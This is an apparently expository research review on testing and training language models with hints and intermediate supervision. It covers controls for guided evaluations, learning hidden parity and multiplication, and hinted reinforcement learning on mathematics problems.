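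In other tests, the useful part of the help is general advice about how to do the task. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) studied a model that wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, the model received instructions chosen to address its mistake, such as grasping an object at its centre. It then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. It recovered from 85.3% of 252 initial failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% when it simply tried again.

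The instructions helped, but matching them to the mistake made no detectable difference. The model recovered from 86.1% of failures when Aphale and Singh gave it instructions meant for a different mistake on the same task, and from the same percentage when they gave it one fixed set of instructions for each task. These controls suggest that the model mainly lacked general guidance on the task. An evaluator who had tested only the matched instructions might have concluded instead that the model was good at using a diagnosis of its errors.

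An evaluator can give a model the method without the intermediate results, as Wang and colleagues did with their lists of steps. If the model succeeds with only the list, it can do the calculations but had trouble finding or following a method. The evaluator could then give it new problems of the same kind, without the list, to see whether it ever chooses the method unaided. This test would not show whether training could teach it to do so.

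### Controls for a sound test

The house problem shows how the main controls could work together. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model can't work out the 150% increase, and therefore states in the problem that the value rose by $120,000. The evaluator could compare the model's success rate on this version with four others:

| Control | What the model receives | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
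| Unaided retries | The original problem, with as many attempts as in the guided test | If the model does equally well, the help added nothing beyond the extra attempts |
| Placeholder | The original problem, plus a note that someone has calculated the increase but without the figure | Any gain over the unaided retries comes from the added text and not from the value |
| Wrong value | A stated increase of $100,000, with the 150% removed | A model that uses the figure correctly will answer $50,000; an answer of $70,000 suggests memorisation |
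| Help with another step | The original problem with Josh's total spending of $130,000 supplied instead, in about as many words | An equal gain suggests that the percentage step is not a special weakness |

The placeholder version keeps the 150% so that the problem remains solvable. A placeholder can't replace unaided retries as a baseline, because meaningless text can distract a model, which could make useless help look valuable by comparison. In an earlier comparison by Aphale and Singh, generic instructions of the same length as the real ones lowered recovery by 30 points compared with trying again.

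Irrelevant text can also improve results. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a small language model trained only on French. Its scores on English tests appeared to rise by 5 to 9 points when the prompt included relevant French–English vocabulary, but part of this gain came from a change in the answer template. With the template held constant, relevant vocabulary raised accuracy by 2.3 points and unrelated vocabulary by 2.6.

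Similarly, İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, gave small models four attempts at each of 40 hard programming tasks. The models solved 10 when the prompts contained real information about errors and 12 when the prompts had the same form but no useful content. With 40 tasks, a difference of two could easily be due to chance, so this doesn't show that the uninformative prompts were better. But if İşcan had tested only the prompts with real information, the 10 solved tasks might have looked like evidence that the information helped.

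## Can teaching the intermediate steps make an unlearnable task learnable?

Intermediate supervision trains the model on the intermediate steps instead of supplying them in the prompt, and afterwards the model may be able to do the task unaided. *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016; first submitted for publication in 2013) reports one of the earliest experiments of this kind.

Gülçehre and Bengio's task uses small black-and-white images that each contain three shapes resembling Tetris pieces. The shapes vary in rotation and size, and the task is to decide whether all three are of the same kind. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Gülçehre and Bengio used 40,000 images to train the standard methods of the time, including decision trees, support vector machines and several types of neural network. All of them got between 49% and 51% of new images wrong, including one network that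 had memorised the training images perfectly.

They then built a network in two parts. The first part processes each of 64 squares in the image separately, and the second combines the results into an answer. They used hints to train the first part to classify the shape in each square, if there was one, and trained the second part on the original question. Once trained, the network needed only the image, without the hints. Its error rate was 3.1% with 40,000 training images and 0.01% with 80,000.

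The published paper also reports partial successes without hints. The same two-part network, trained only on the final answers, had an error rate of 36% with 40,000 images and 12.4% with 80,000. A larger version got down to 6.7%, and even a network without the two-part design reached 32%. The task was therefore unlearnable only for particular methods with particular amounts of data. The hints still made a large difference, and Gülçehre and Bengio leave open whether a network without them would eventually reach zero errors.

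The network needed the hints only briefly. In another run, it trained with hints for a single pass through 40,000 images and still got 39% of new images wrong. It then trained on the final answers alone and reached zero errors within 18 more passes. The brief training with hints had moved the weights to a point from which training without them could succeed.

### Tasks that a network cannot represent

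A network can represent a task if some setting of its weights produces the right answers. Training has to find that setting, usually by starting from random weights and repeatedly changing them slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method, called gradient descent, can stall far from a good setting.

In the shape experiment, training with hints found a good setting of the weights. The network trained without hints had the same design, so its errors came from the training. Intermediate supervision can fix this kind of failure, but it can't help if no setting of the weights would work.

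In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared tasks of both kinds using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it produces any output.

One task is equivalent to tracking an icosahedron, a solid with 20 faces, through a series of rotations and naming its final orientation out of 60. Another is equivalent to tracking both a rotating tetrahedron and a five-position dial, which also gives 60 possible answers. The third is parity, which means determining whether a string of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd number of 1s. The transformers had to answer in a single pass. Some trained only on the final answers, and others also trained on the correct running result at every position.

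| Task | Is there a fixed-depth solution for inputs of any length? | Trained on final answers | Also trained on running results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icosahedron | No | Chance | Fails beyond a length that depends on the number of layers |
| Tetrahedron and dial | Yes | Chance | 25% correct at 128 steps |
| Parity | Yes | 66% correct for 8 bits, chance for longer strings | At least 99.7% correct in 15 of 18 runs, chance in the other three |

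Parity is the clearest case of a task that a network can represent but learns only with intermediate supervision. Even with supervision at every step, accuracy on the icosahedron task collapsed at 16 rotations with two layers and at 64 with four, though eight layers still gave 89% at 64. He et al. proved that, for any fixed number of layers, accuracy falls to about chance once the series of rotations is long enough. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption about what circuits of fixed depth can compute.

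The tetrahedron task shows that supervision can also fail when a solution exists. The transformers learned to narrow the answer to four candidates and then guessed among them. But the mathematics guarantees only that circuits of some fixed depth can solve the task, so the four layers used here may have been too few.

Writing down the steps changes what a transformer can compute. When He and colleagues trained transformers to write the orientation after every rotation, the models solved the icosahedron task at every length tested, up to 128. The model reads each written result back as input, which gives it another pass through its layers. Intermediate supervision can therefore either help training find a solution that fits in one pass or teach a model to write out steps that it will always need.

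### Finding a hidden subset of bits

Parity is harder if only some of the bits count and the learner has to discover which. Suppose the input has eight bits and the hidden subset is positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. The input 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 has the values 1, 1, 1 and 0 in those positions. These values add up to 3, which is odd, so the answer is 1.

When a learner is trained only on random inputs and final answers, finding some but not all of the relevant positions doesn't improve its accuracy. If it has found positions 2, 3 and 5 but not 8, its answers are still correct only half the time, because bit 8 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the answer when it is 1.

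Now suppose that each training example also gives the running parity of the hidden bits:

| Hidden bits included | Their values | Running parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 (the answer) |

The first running parity always equals bit 2, while any other bit matches it only half the time, so a few examples are enough to identify position 2. The second running parity differs from the first exactly when bit 3 is 1, which identifies position 3 in the same way. The learner can therefore do four easy searches among eight positions instead of one search among the 70 subsets of four. When 16 of 32 bits count, it can do 16 searches among 32 positions instead of one among about 600 million subsets.

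Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explain why gradient descent struggles without such hints. The gradient tells the training program how to change each weight. They calculated how much it varies with the choice of hidden subset:

variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2^d

Here d is the number of bits, 2^d is the number of possible subsets, and G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With 30 bits, the right-hand side is G² divided by more than a billion. The gradient is then almost the same whichever subset is correct, so following it gives almost no information about the subset. In their experiment, a network large enough to represent every possible parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

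They also compared end-to-end training, which uses only the final answer, with training that decomposes the task. Each example contained several images of a line sloping up or down, and the network had to classify the number of downward slopes as odd or even. End-to-end training worked with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 updates. When the network also trained on the slope of each line, it learned the task within 2,500 updates.

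Gülçehre and Bengio had attributed similar failures to "effective local minima", their term for any point where training gets stuck. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue more specifically that training fails because the useful part of the gradient is tiny compared with the noise. If they are right, a larger network won't necessarily help, but hints can, because they make the gradient more informative.

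Even hidden parity can be learned under some conditions. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports successful end-to-end training when only three of 50 bits count. If the answers contain no errors, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so a standard method for solving linear equations also finds the subset quickly. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argues that gradient descent could learn random parities from carefully constructed starting weights, although networks normally start from random ones.

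### A proof that intermediate supervision can work

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that training succeeds for a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, when it trains on the input, the intermediate results and the answer as one long sequence. More informative gradients alone don't guarantee this. At test time, the network receives only the input and must produce the intermediate results itself.

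Their main theorem states that there is a yes-or-no problem, which can be made larger by increasing its size d, with two properties:

- With intermediate supervision, the network can reach any error rate ε above zero, and the number of training updates needed grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε. Polynomial growth means growth like d² or d³ and not like 2^d.
- Without intermediate supervision, every learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time has an error rate above 1/2 − ε, for any fixed ε above zero. It does essentially no better than guessing.

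The second property depends on one of two unproved assumptions. One, standard in cryptography, is that some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to any efficient program without it. A program that could learn to predict such a function from examples would break the cryptography. The other, from complexity theory, is that certain computational problems are hard.

Wies and colleagues need neither assumption for hidden parity, but their negative result is narrower because it covers only gradient descent that uses the full gradient at every update. Developers normally estimate the gradient from small batches of examples.

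The guarantee also requires "sufficient" intermediate supervision, which is demanding. A circuit of simple logic gates can calculate any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, and the number of gates grows polynomially with input size. In the proof, the training data include the correct output of every gate, so each step depends on only a few earlier results and is easy to learn. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate results could give a similar advantage.

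The steps in a guided test, such as translating a sentence into algebra, are usually much larger than those in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on them would work. Correct steps are also hard to collect in large numbers, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out.

Mistakes can accumulate when the network relies on its own intermediate results. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, each measured when all earlier results are correct. If a task has 15 steps and each goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

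They also tested a transformer about the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time. The task was to compute the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 32. The hints were the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to all 16. The transformer learned the task easily with these hints, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. The hints may not need a consistent order, since transformers in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) learned parity from examples that listed the steps in different orders.

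### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a similar effect in ordinary arithmetic. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly, starting with the last digit. After training on about 80,000 examples, it got only about 1% of the answers completely right. A 12-layer version did no better.

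The small transformer got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the digits near both ends of the answer but failed on those in the middle, which depend on more of the digits in the original numbers. If its errors had been independent and equally common in every position, about 19% of its eight-digit answers would have been correct.

Long multiplication deals with this by keeping a running sum for each column. To multiply 12 by 34:

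1. The units column is 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8.
2. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4. Write 4, giving 408.

The running sums are 8, 10 and 4. Bai and colleagues added a second training goal of making these sums easy to read from the transformer's internal activity with a linear formula. The same two-layer transformer then got 99% of answers right. It still wrote only the answer, so the improvement didn't come from the extra passes that written steps provide. Two layers were enough for the task, but ordinary training had not found the solution.

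The 1% baseline comes from small transformers trained from scratch. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%.

### Removing the hints one at a time

Models that learn by writing out steps may come to depend on them. In experiments by He and colleagues, transformers solved parity perfectly when they wrote every running result but fell to chance when the researchers erased those results, even though a single pass can solve parity.

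One remedy is to remove the steps gradually during training. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues trained the two-layer transformer on fully worked multiplications, deleting a few more symbols from the start of the working after each pass through the data. By the end, the model wrote only the answer, with 100% accuracy.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that this method can work for hidden parity. In the eight-bit example, training would go through four stages:

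1. The transformer trains on all the running parities. To predict the first one directly from the input, it learns to use bit 2.
2. The first running parity disappears from the training data, and the transformer has to produce the second one directly. It already uses bit 2, so it only has to find bit 3.
3. The second running parity disappears as well, and the transformer has to find bit 5.
4. Only the final answer remains, and the transformer has to find bit 8.

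Each stage adds one position, so the transformer never has to search for the whole subset at once. At the end, it sums the four bits and outputs whether the total is odd.

The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer. Tsilivis and colleagues build in the rule that turns a total into "odd" or "even", so training only has to find which bits to add. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also analyses parity, but removes the steps in groups, one for each level of a tree of partial parities.

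The method also worked in experiments with a more ordinary network. Tsilivis and colleagues used 25 bits, only 12 of which affected the answer, and made 10% of the training answers wrong. The network failed to learn from the answers alone but succeeded when they removed the hints one at a time. Training on a random mixture of examples with different numbers of hints also worked, which suggests that a strict order of removal isn't essential. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that revealing part of a solution can also make a task built from parities learnable in reinforcement learning.

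Results were less consistent when transformers had to keep a running total that returns to zero whenever it reaches a set number, like the hours on a clock. Training on final answers alone failed. When the intermediate steps were gradually removed, some runs ended with over 95% accuracy and others did no better than chance. Success was less common when the total restarted at a prime number, such as 11 or 13, than when it restarted at 14, 15 or 16.

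As Tsilivis and colleagues removed more of the intermediate steps, accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, such as ones with unusually large sums. Transformers that kept writing their steps lost little or no accuracy on those inputs. Some of the transformers had apparently learned shortcuts that worked mainly on inputs like those in training. A good score without hints can therefore overstate how well a model has learned the task, unless the test also includes unfamiliar kinds of input.

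### Hints that the network learns separately

A network can learn to predict the hints without learning to use them. Evidence for this comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, where researchers train networks to carry out standard algorithms for tasks such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. The training data often include every intermediate state of the algorithm as a hint.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, examined networks trained on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list one item at a time. After each processing step, they compared the network's provisional results with its final answer. The network trained with hints followed the order of the algorithm but had trouble connecting the intermediate results to the final answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest it may treat the hints as a separate task.

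In these networks, one component reads the hints from the network's internal state and another reads the final answer, so training can improve both without making the answer depend on the hints. In the parity experiments by Wies and colleagues, by contrast, the network received its own intermediate results as input when it produced the answer, and the answer followed from them by a simple rule.

Hints can also impose an unsuitable method. Insertion sort handles items one after another, but the network trained without hints computed almost all of its answer in the first few steps, apparently by processing many items in parallel. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's improved version without hints scored 98.7% on sorting, versus 95.2% for the best earlier method.

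This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. The improved network had a different design from earlier ones without hints, and it was also trained to treat lists with the same relative order alike, which is useful prior knowledge about sorting. Networks can also learn to sort from final answers alone, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on hidden parity. It does show that accurate intermediate results don't prove that a network uses them. If the network receives its own intermediate results as input, researchers can check this more directly with the wrong-value control from a guided test.

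## If a language model succeeds with hints, can it be trained to succeed without them?

Training on intermediate steps can teach small networks tasks, such as hidden parity, that they fail to learn from final answers alone. Language models have already learned a great deal from text, and developers often train them on hard problems with reinforcement learning. Several research groups have added hints to this training and then tested the models without hints. In most of these experiments, models trained with hints did better than models trained without them. But in the experiment that tracked the hinted problems most closely, the model still couldn't solve most of them without hints.

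### Why training stalls when every attempt fails

Most of these studies use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training program then calculates its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

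Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how often a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance is

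1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 20 | 56% |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% |
| 19 in 20 | 56% |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would need 625 groups on average to produce a useful one. If a hint raises the rate to 1 in 20, more than half the groups are useful. A hint that gives away too much leaves few useful groups, because the model then succeeds almost every time.

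Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about stalled training in *QuestA*. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt. If training makes 10,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that they all fail and the weights never change. More attempts would make a success more likely, so a stall doesn't show that the model can't learn the task.

Adding easier problems to the training set may not overcome the stall. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but it then levelled off below what the model achieved by training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those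 that don't.

### How a hint restores the signal

Li and colleagues' argument for hints treats a solution as two parts. Suppose the model writes a suitable opening in 1 of 500 attempts and, given such an opening, finishes correctly in 1 of 20. Its unaided success rate is then

1/500 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

If the prompt supplies the opening, the model only has to get the rest right, which has a probability of 1 in 20. If the two parts are equally hard, each has a probability of 1 in 100, and the hint reduces the average number of attempts needed from 10,000 to 100. In general, a hint that covers half the difficulty reduces the number of attempts to about the square root of the original number.

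Suppose training with the hint raises the chance of finishing correctly from 1 in 20 to 4 in 5. If this skill carries over to openings the model writes itself, the unaided success rate rises to 1/500 × 4/5, or 1 in 625, even though the model hasn't practiced writing openings. About 1 in 40 unaided groups is now useful, up from 1 in 625. Training without the hint can then reinforce the rare attempts in which the model finds a good opening.

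Training with hints teaches a model to succeed without them only if the skill carries over to unaided attempts. Li and colleagues prove that hinted training can succeed, but their proof replaces the network with a table of probabilities and applies the results of hinted attempts directly to the unaided question. The proof therefore assumes that the skill carries over, which the experiments need to demonstrate.

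### When success with a hint carries over

Training with hints can teach a model a method that works only with hints. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Off-Context GRPO*. A model can choose between a shortcut and a careful method. The shortcut always works with the hint and never works without it, while the careful method works 30% of the time either way. Training on hinted attempts favours the shortcut, so success with the hint approaches 100% and success without it falls to zero.

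Qu and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They trained their model on an equal mixture of hard problems and the same problems with the opening of a written solution added. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. They normally instructed the model to study the partial solution and build on it. In a second run, they instructed it to continue without repeating or referring to any of the supplied text.

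The second instruction increased success with the hint but reduced unaided success, so a test that measured only success with the hint would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model that goes back over the supplied steps also practises reasoning from points it could reach by itself. When the two models worked unaided, solutions from the normal run reused more of the hint's ideas.

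*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model relies on a hint. It takes the correct solutions that the model wrote with the hint and compares their probability with and without it. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and ρ is the average logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, then

unaided success rate ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

Suppose the success rate with a hint is 1 in 20. If the hint typically makes the model's correct solutions 10 times as likely, the unaided rate is at least 1 in 200. If it makes them 1,000 times as likely, the lower bound falls to 1 in 20,000. The bound applies to the model's current weights, so it doesn't predict how much further training would help. It also shows why counting supplied steps can be misleading, since one step the model would never have found may matter more than three it would probably have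 written anyway.

Agrawal and colleagues use the same comparison to correct the training. They multiply the effect of each hinted attempt by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it, so successes that depend heavily on the hint count for less. On average, the multiplier for a successful attempt equals the unaided success rate divided by the hinted one, which is 1/500 in the example above. An exact correction would therefore remove most of the signal that the hint had added. In practice, they apply the correction to each token separately and limit its size.

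### Gains on new problems

Li and colleagues trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on problems that it rarely or never solved. Each prompt initially included the first half of a written solution, which they cut to the first quarter after 100 of the 2,000 training steps. The model's accuracy without hints on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Training on the same problems without hints raised it to 60.4%, so the hints account for about 3 of the 10 points gained. Hints also made training faster, and the hinted model reached 61.1% after 1,100 steps.

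Keeping half the solution in the prompt for all 2,000 training steps gave 60.3%, no better than training without hints. Half a solution can include most of the hard steps. One of the problems asks for the possible values of f(1000), where f satisfies a complicated equation. The hint states that f either leaves an even number unchanged or swaps it with another even number. The model has little left to do except conclude that f(1000) can be any even number.

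In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with hints of increasing detail, starting with a key concept, then a plan, then concrete calculation steps. A stronger model wrote the hints from reference solutions. The model being trained received no hints for the first 15% of training, so that it could first learn what it could unaided. After that, it received hints only on problems where every attempt in a group had failed. Giving hints from the start lowered the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 9% in relative terms.

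With the delayed hints, that model averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.2% when trained without hints. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 37.3% instead of 32.3%. Four other models gained between 2.7 and 3.9 points on the mathematics benchmarks. However, some of these benchmarks are small. The largest improvement, from 30.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME competition, is four more problems out of 30, with one answer per problem.

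Liao and colleagues reran this method using its public code, with different training problems and a different model writing the hints. All three models they trained scored 0.1 to 0.4 points lower on average with this method than when trained without hints. They had not selected hard problems for training, which may have made the hints less useful. But this can't fully explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues had also found a gain on unfiltered problems.

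In Liao and colleagues' own method, when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, it reads a reference solution and writes itself a hint, such as a plan. This improved average unaided accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 points over training without hints, but took 2.3 times as long on the one model for which they report training times. A faster version, which took 1.2 times as long, gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation.

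Hints made a clearer difference when all the training problems were very hard. Liao and colleagues selected 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never answered correctly in earlier training. When the model trained on them without hints, its benchmark accuracy rose slightly and then declined, apparently because it overfitted to the few problems it could solve. When it trained with hints it had written itself, its accuracy improved steadily.

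Agrawal and colleagues used the opening of a reference solution as the hint, together with their correction. The table shows unaided accuracy in the four studies. Each study used a different set of benchmarks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nemotron-1.5B | 53.1% | 60.4% | 63.3% |
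| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 27.8% | 31.7% |

Training with hints did not improve every measure. On OmniMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, Agrawal and colleagues found a single-attempt success rate of 24.3% after training with hints, compared with 22.0% after training without them. But the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was lower with hints, at 44.3% compared with 45.9%. Smaller models also benefited less reliably. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two of the three uncorrected hint methods did worse on average than training without hints, although the corrected method still did better.

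Hints can also improve the examples used for fine-tuning. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had a large model write solutions while another model checked them against a reference. When a solution stopped making progress, the checker cut it back to the last useful step and inserted a hint. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the finished solutions.

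Without help, the smaller model solved 64.4% of recent AIME problems, compared with 60.6% after training on the large model's unedited solutions. Its average score on olympiad proofs rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. This experiment shows that hints can produce better teaching material, but the smaller model never attempted the problems with hints itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's own success with hints predicts what it will learn.

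### Progress on the problems that needed hints

Better benchmark scores don't show that a model has learned the particular problems it could previously solve only with help. Agrawal and colleagues tested this directly on 595 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts. For each problem, they supplied the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the reference solution and looked for the lowest level at which the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts. They then trained on the original problems together with these hinted versions. The unaided results on the same 595 problems were:

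| Training | Success rate on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Without hints | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| With hints, using Qu and colleagues' method | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| With hints and the correction | 6.2% | 14.8% |

Hints roughly doubled the share of problems that the model could solve in 16 attempts, but about 85% remained unsolved. Success with hints was therefore a poor predictor of whether this amount of training would enable the model to solve a particular problem without them. Training made only four passes through the problems and updated only a small set of added weights, so training for longer or updating more weights might have taught the model to solve more of them.

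The untrained model solved 4.7% of the problems, or about 28, when given another 16 attempts, even though the problems had been selected because it failed each of them 64 times. An evaluator who retested such problems only after training would wrongly count some of these as newly learned.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model went from solving a problem with a hint to solving it unaided during the first 300 training steps. Training with hints produced 2,670 such cases for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 483 for the 7B version. For training without hints, they counted how often a model went from complete failure on a problem to success, which happened 1,123 and 434 times, respectively. These counts suggest that many hinted problems became solvable without hints, but some of the successes could be luck on problems whose underlying success rate had barely changed.

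A model can get better at the problems it practises without getting better at new ones. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the solution openings with five levels of written hints, ranging from feedback on a failed attempt to a paraphrase of the full solution. When they fixed the level for each problem before training, the model solved 11.7% of the practised problems in 16 attempts, compared with 7.2% without hints. But its single-attempt accuracy on new problems was lower than without hints on three of five benchmarks.

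When the hint level was instead chosen during training, according to what the model currently needed, the model solved only 7.8% of the practised problems but improved on all five benchmarks. It may have learned general skills from the hinted problems without mastering those problems.

None of these studies reports whether the amount of help the model needed on a problem predicted whether it later learned to solve it. Agrawal and colleagues could easily check this, because they recorded the lowest successful level of help for each problem before training. They could compare the share of problems learned when the model had needed 20% of the solution with the share learned when it had needed 80%. They would also need to allow for differences in the unaided success rate, which might predict learning just as well.

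The closest comparison comes from Mahdavi and colleagues, who removed 219 training solutions that had involved the strongest hints without verified progress. The smaller model's results hardly changed, with AIME accuracy going from 64.4% to 64.2% and the proof score from 1.15 to 1.14. But the strength of the hints reflected how much help the large model needed, not how much the smaller model trained on the solutions would have needed.

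### New abilities or more reliable ones

Whether success with hints is evidence that a model can learn to succeed without them also depends on what reinforcement learning does. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues argue that it mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally. They found that the original models could already generate the reasoning in the trained models' solutions, and that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training.

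A model can become more accurate on a single attempt while solving fewer problems when given many. Suppose it solves an easier problem in 30% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. With 256 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate on the easier problem to 95% but lowers its rate on the harder one to zero, its average pass@1 rises from 16% to about 48%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

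Li and colleagues found that training on easy problems lowered the success rate over many attempts, while training on hard ones raised it, though slowly. Hints sped up training on the hard problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@n gives credit for right answers reached through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Under the paper's stricter measure, which also requires correct reasoning, training improved results at every number of attempts.

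*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models learned to solve families of artificial programming problems after many initial attempts had all failed. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time during training, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a task even if it fails in many samples before training, though the original model may have had a tiny chance of success.

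In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the models on a teacher's solutions to only about 20 problems, chosen near or beyond the limit of what the models could solve in 256 attempts, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

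Before training, the five models failed a combined 538 test problems in 256 attempts. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had previously solved, so total failures fell to 350. Chance alone would probably move some problems in each direction, so the drop in total failures is more informative than the 226 newly solved problems.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new skills by improving simple steps a model already performs, until it can combine them into solutions it did not produce before. If a task requires ten independent steps, raising a model's reliability on each from 50% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from about 0.1% to 60%. One could describe this as a new ability to solve the task or as greater reliability at the steps.

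Hinted training doesn't settle the dispute, because hints taken from a reference solution contain information the model didn't generate. Yue and colleagues themselves conclude that a model can acquire new patterns of reasoning by training on a stronger model's solutions. A task could therefore be out of reach for reinforcement learning alone, with any realistic amount of training, and still be learnable with hints. An evaluator who calls a task learnable because a model succeeded with hints needs to specify which kind of training they have in mind.

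## What does failure despite the help show?

When a model still fails after an evaluator has supplied some of the steps, the simplest reading is that the task is beyond it. If the help removed the other obstacles, the model must be unable to do what remains. An and colleagues use the strictest form of this argument when they label a task "intractable", since the model fails even with only the last step left to do.

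Failure despite the help shows that a task is beyond the model's reach only if the help suited the model, the model used it, the remaining part was short enough to carry out without a slip, the test recorded the result correctly, and the model made enough attempts to rule out bad luck. Any of these conditions can be unmet for a task the model is able to do.

### Wrong or unsuitable help

On one set of robot tasks, the outcome depended almost entirely on the kind of help. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that controlled a simulated robot arm by writing programs. The model revised its program after a failure and kept a written library of lessons for later tasks. It failed all 50 test trials on each of seven tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate to the front of a stove.

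Some of the lessons in the library were wrong, including claims that certain steps were physically impossible. Sun and colleagues first removed or rewrote all such claims and told the model to try three different strategies before giving up. The model then succeeded in 9 of 350 trials. It succeeded in 342 when they instead gave it strategies and code sketches that Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, had compiled for the same tasks.

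An evaluator who had tried only the first kind of help would probably have concluded that the tasks were beyond the model. The second result shows that Qwen could carry out a good strategy but had trouble finding one. Because the second kind of help included code, Sun and colleagues treat the 342 successes as an upper limit on what a better library could achieve.

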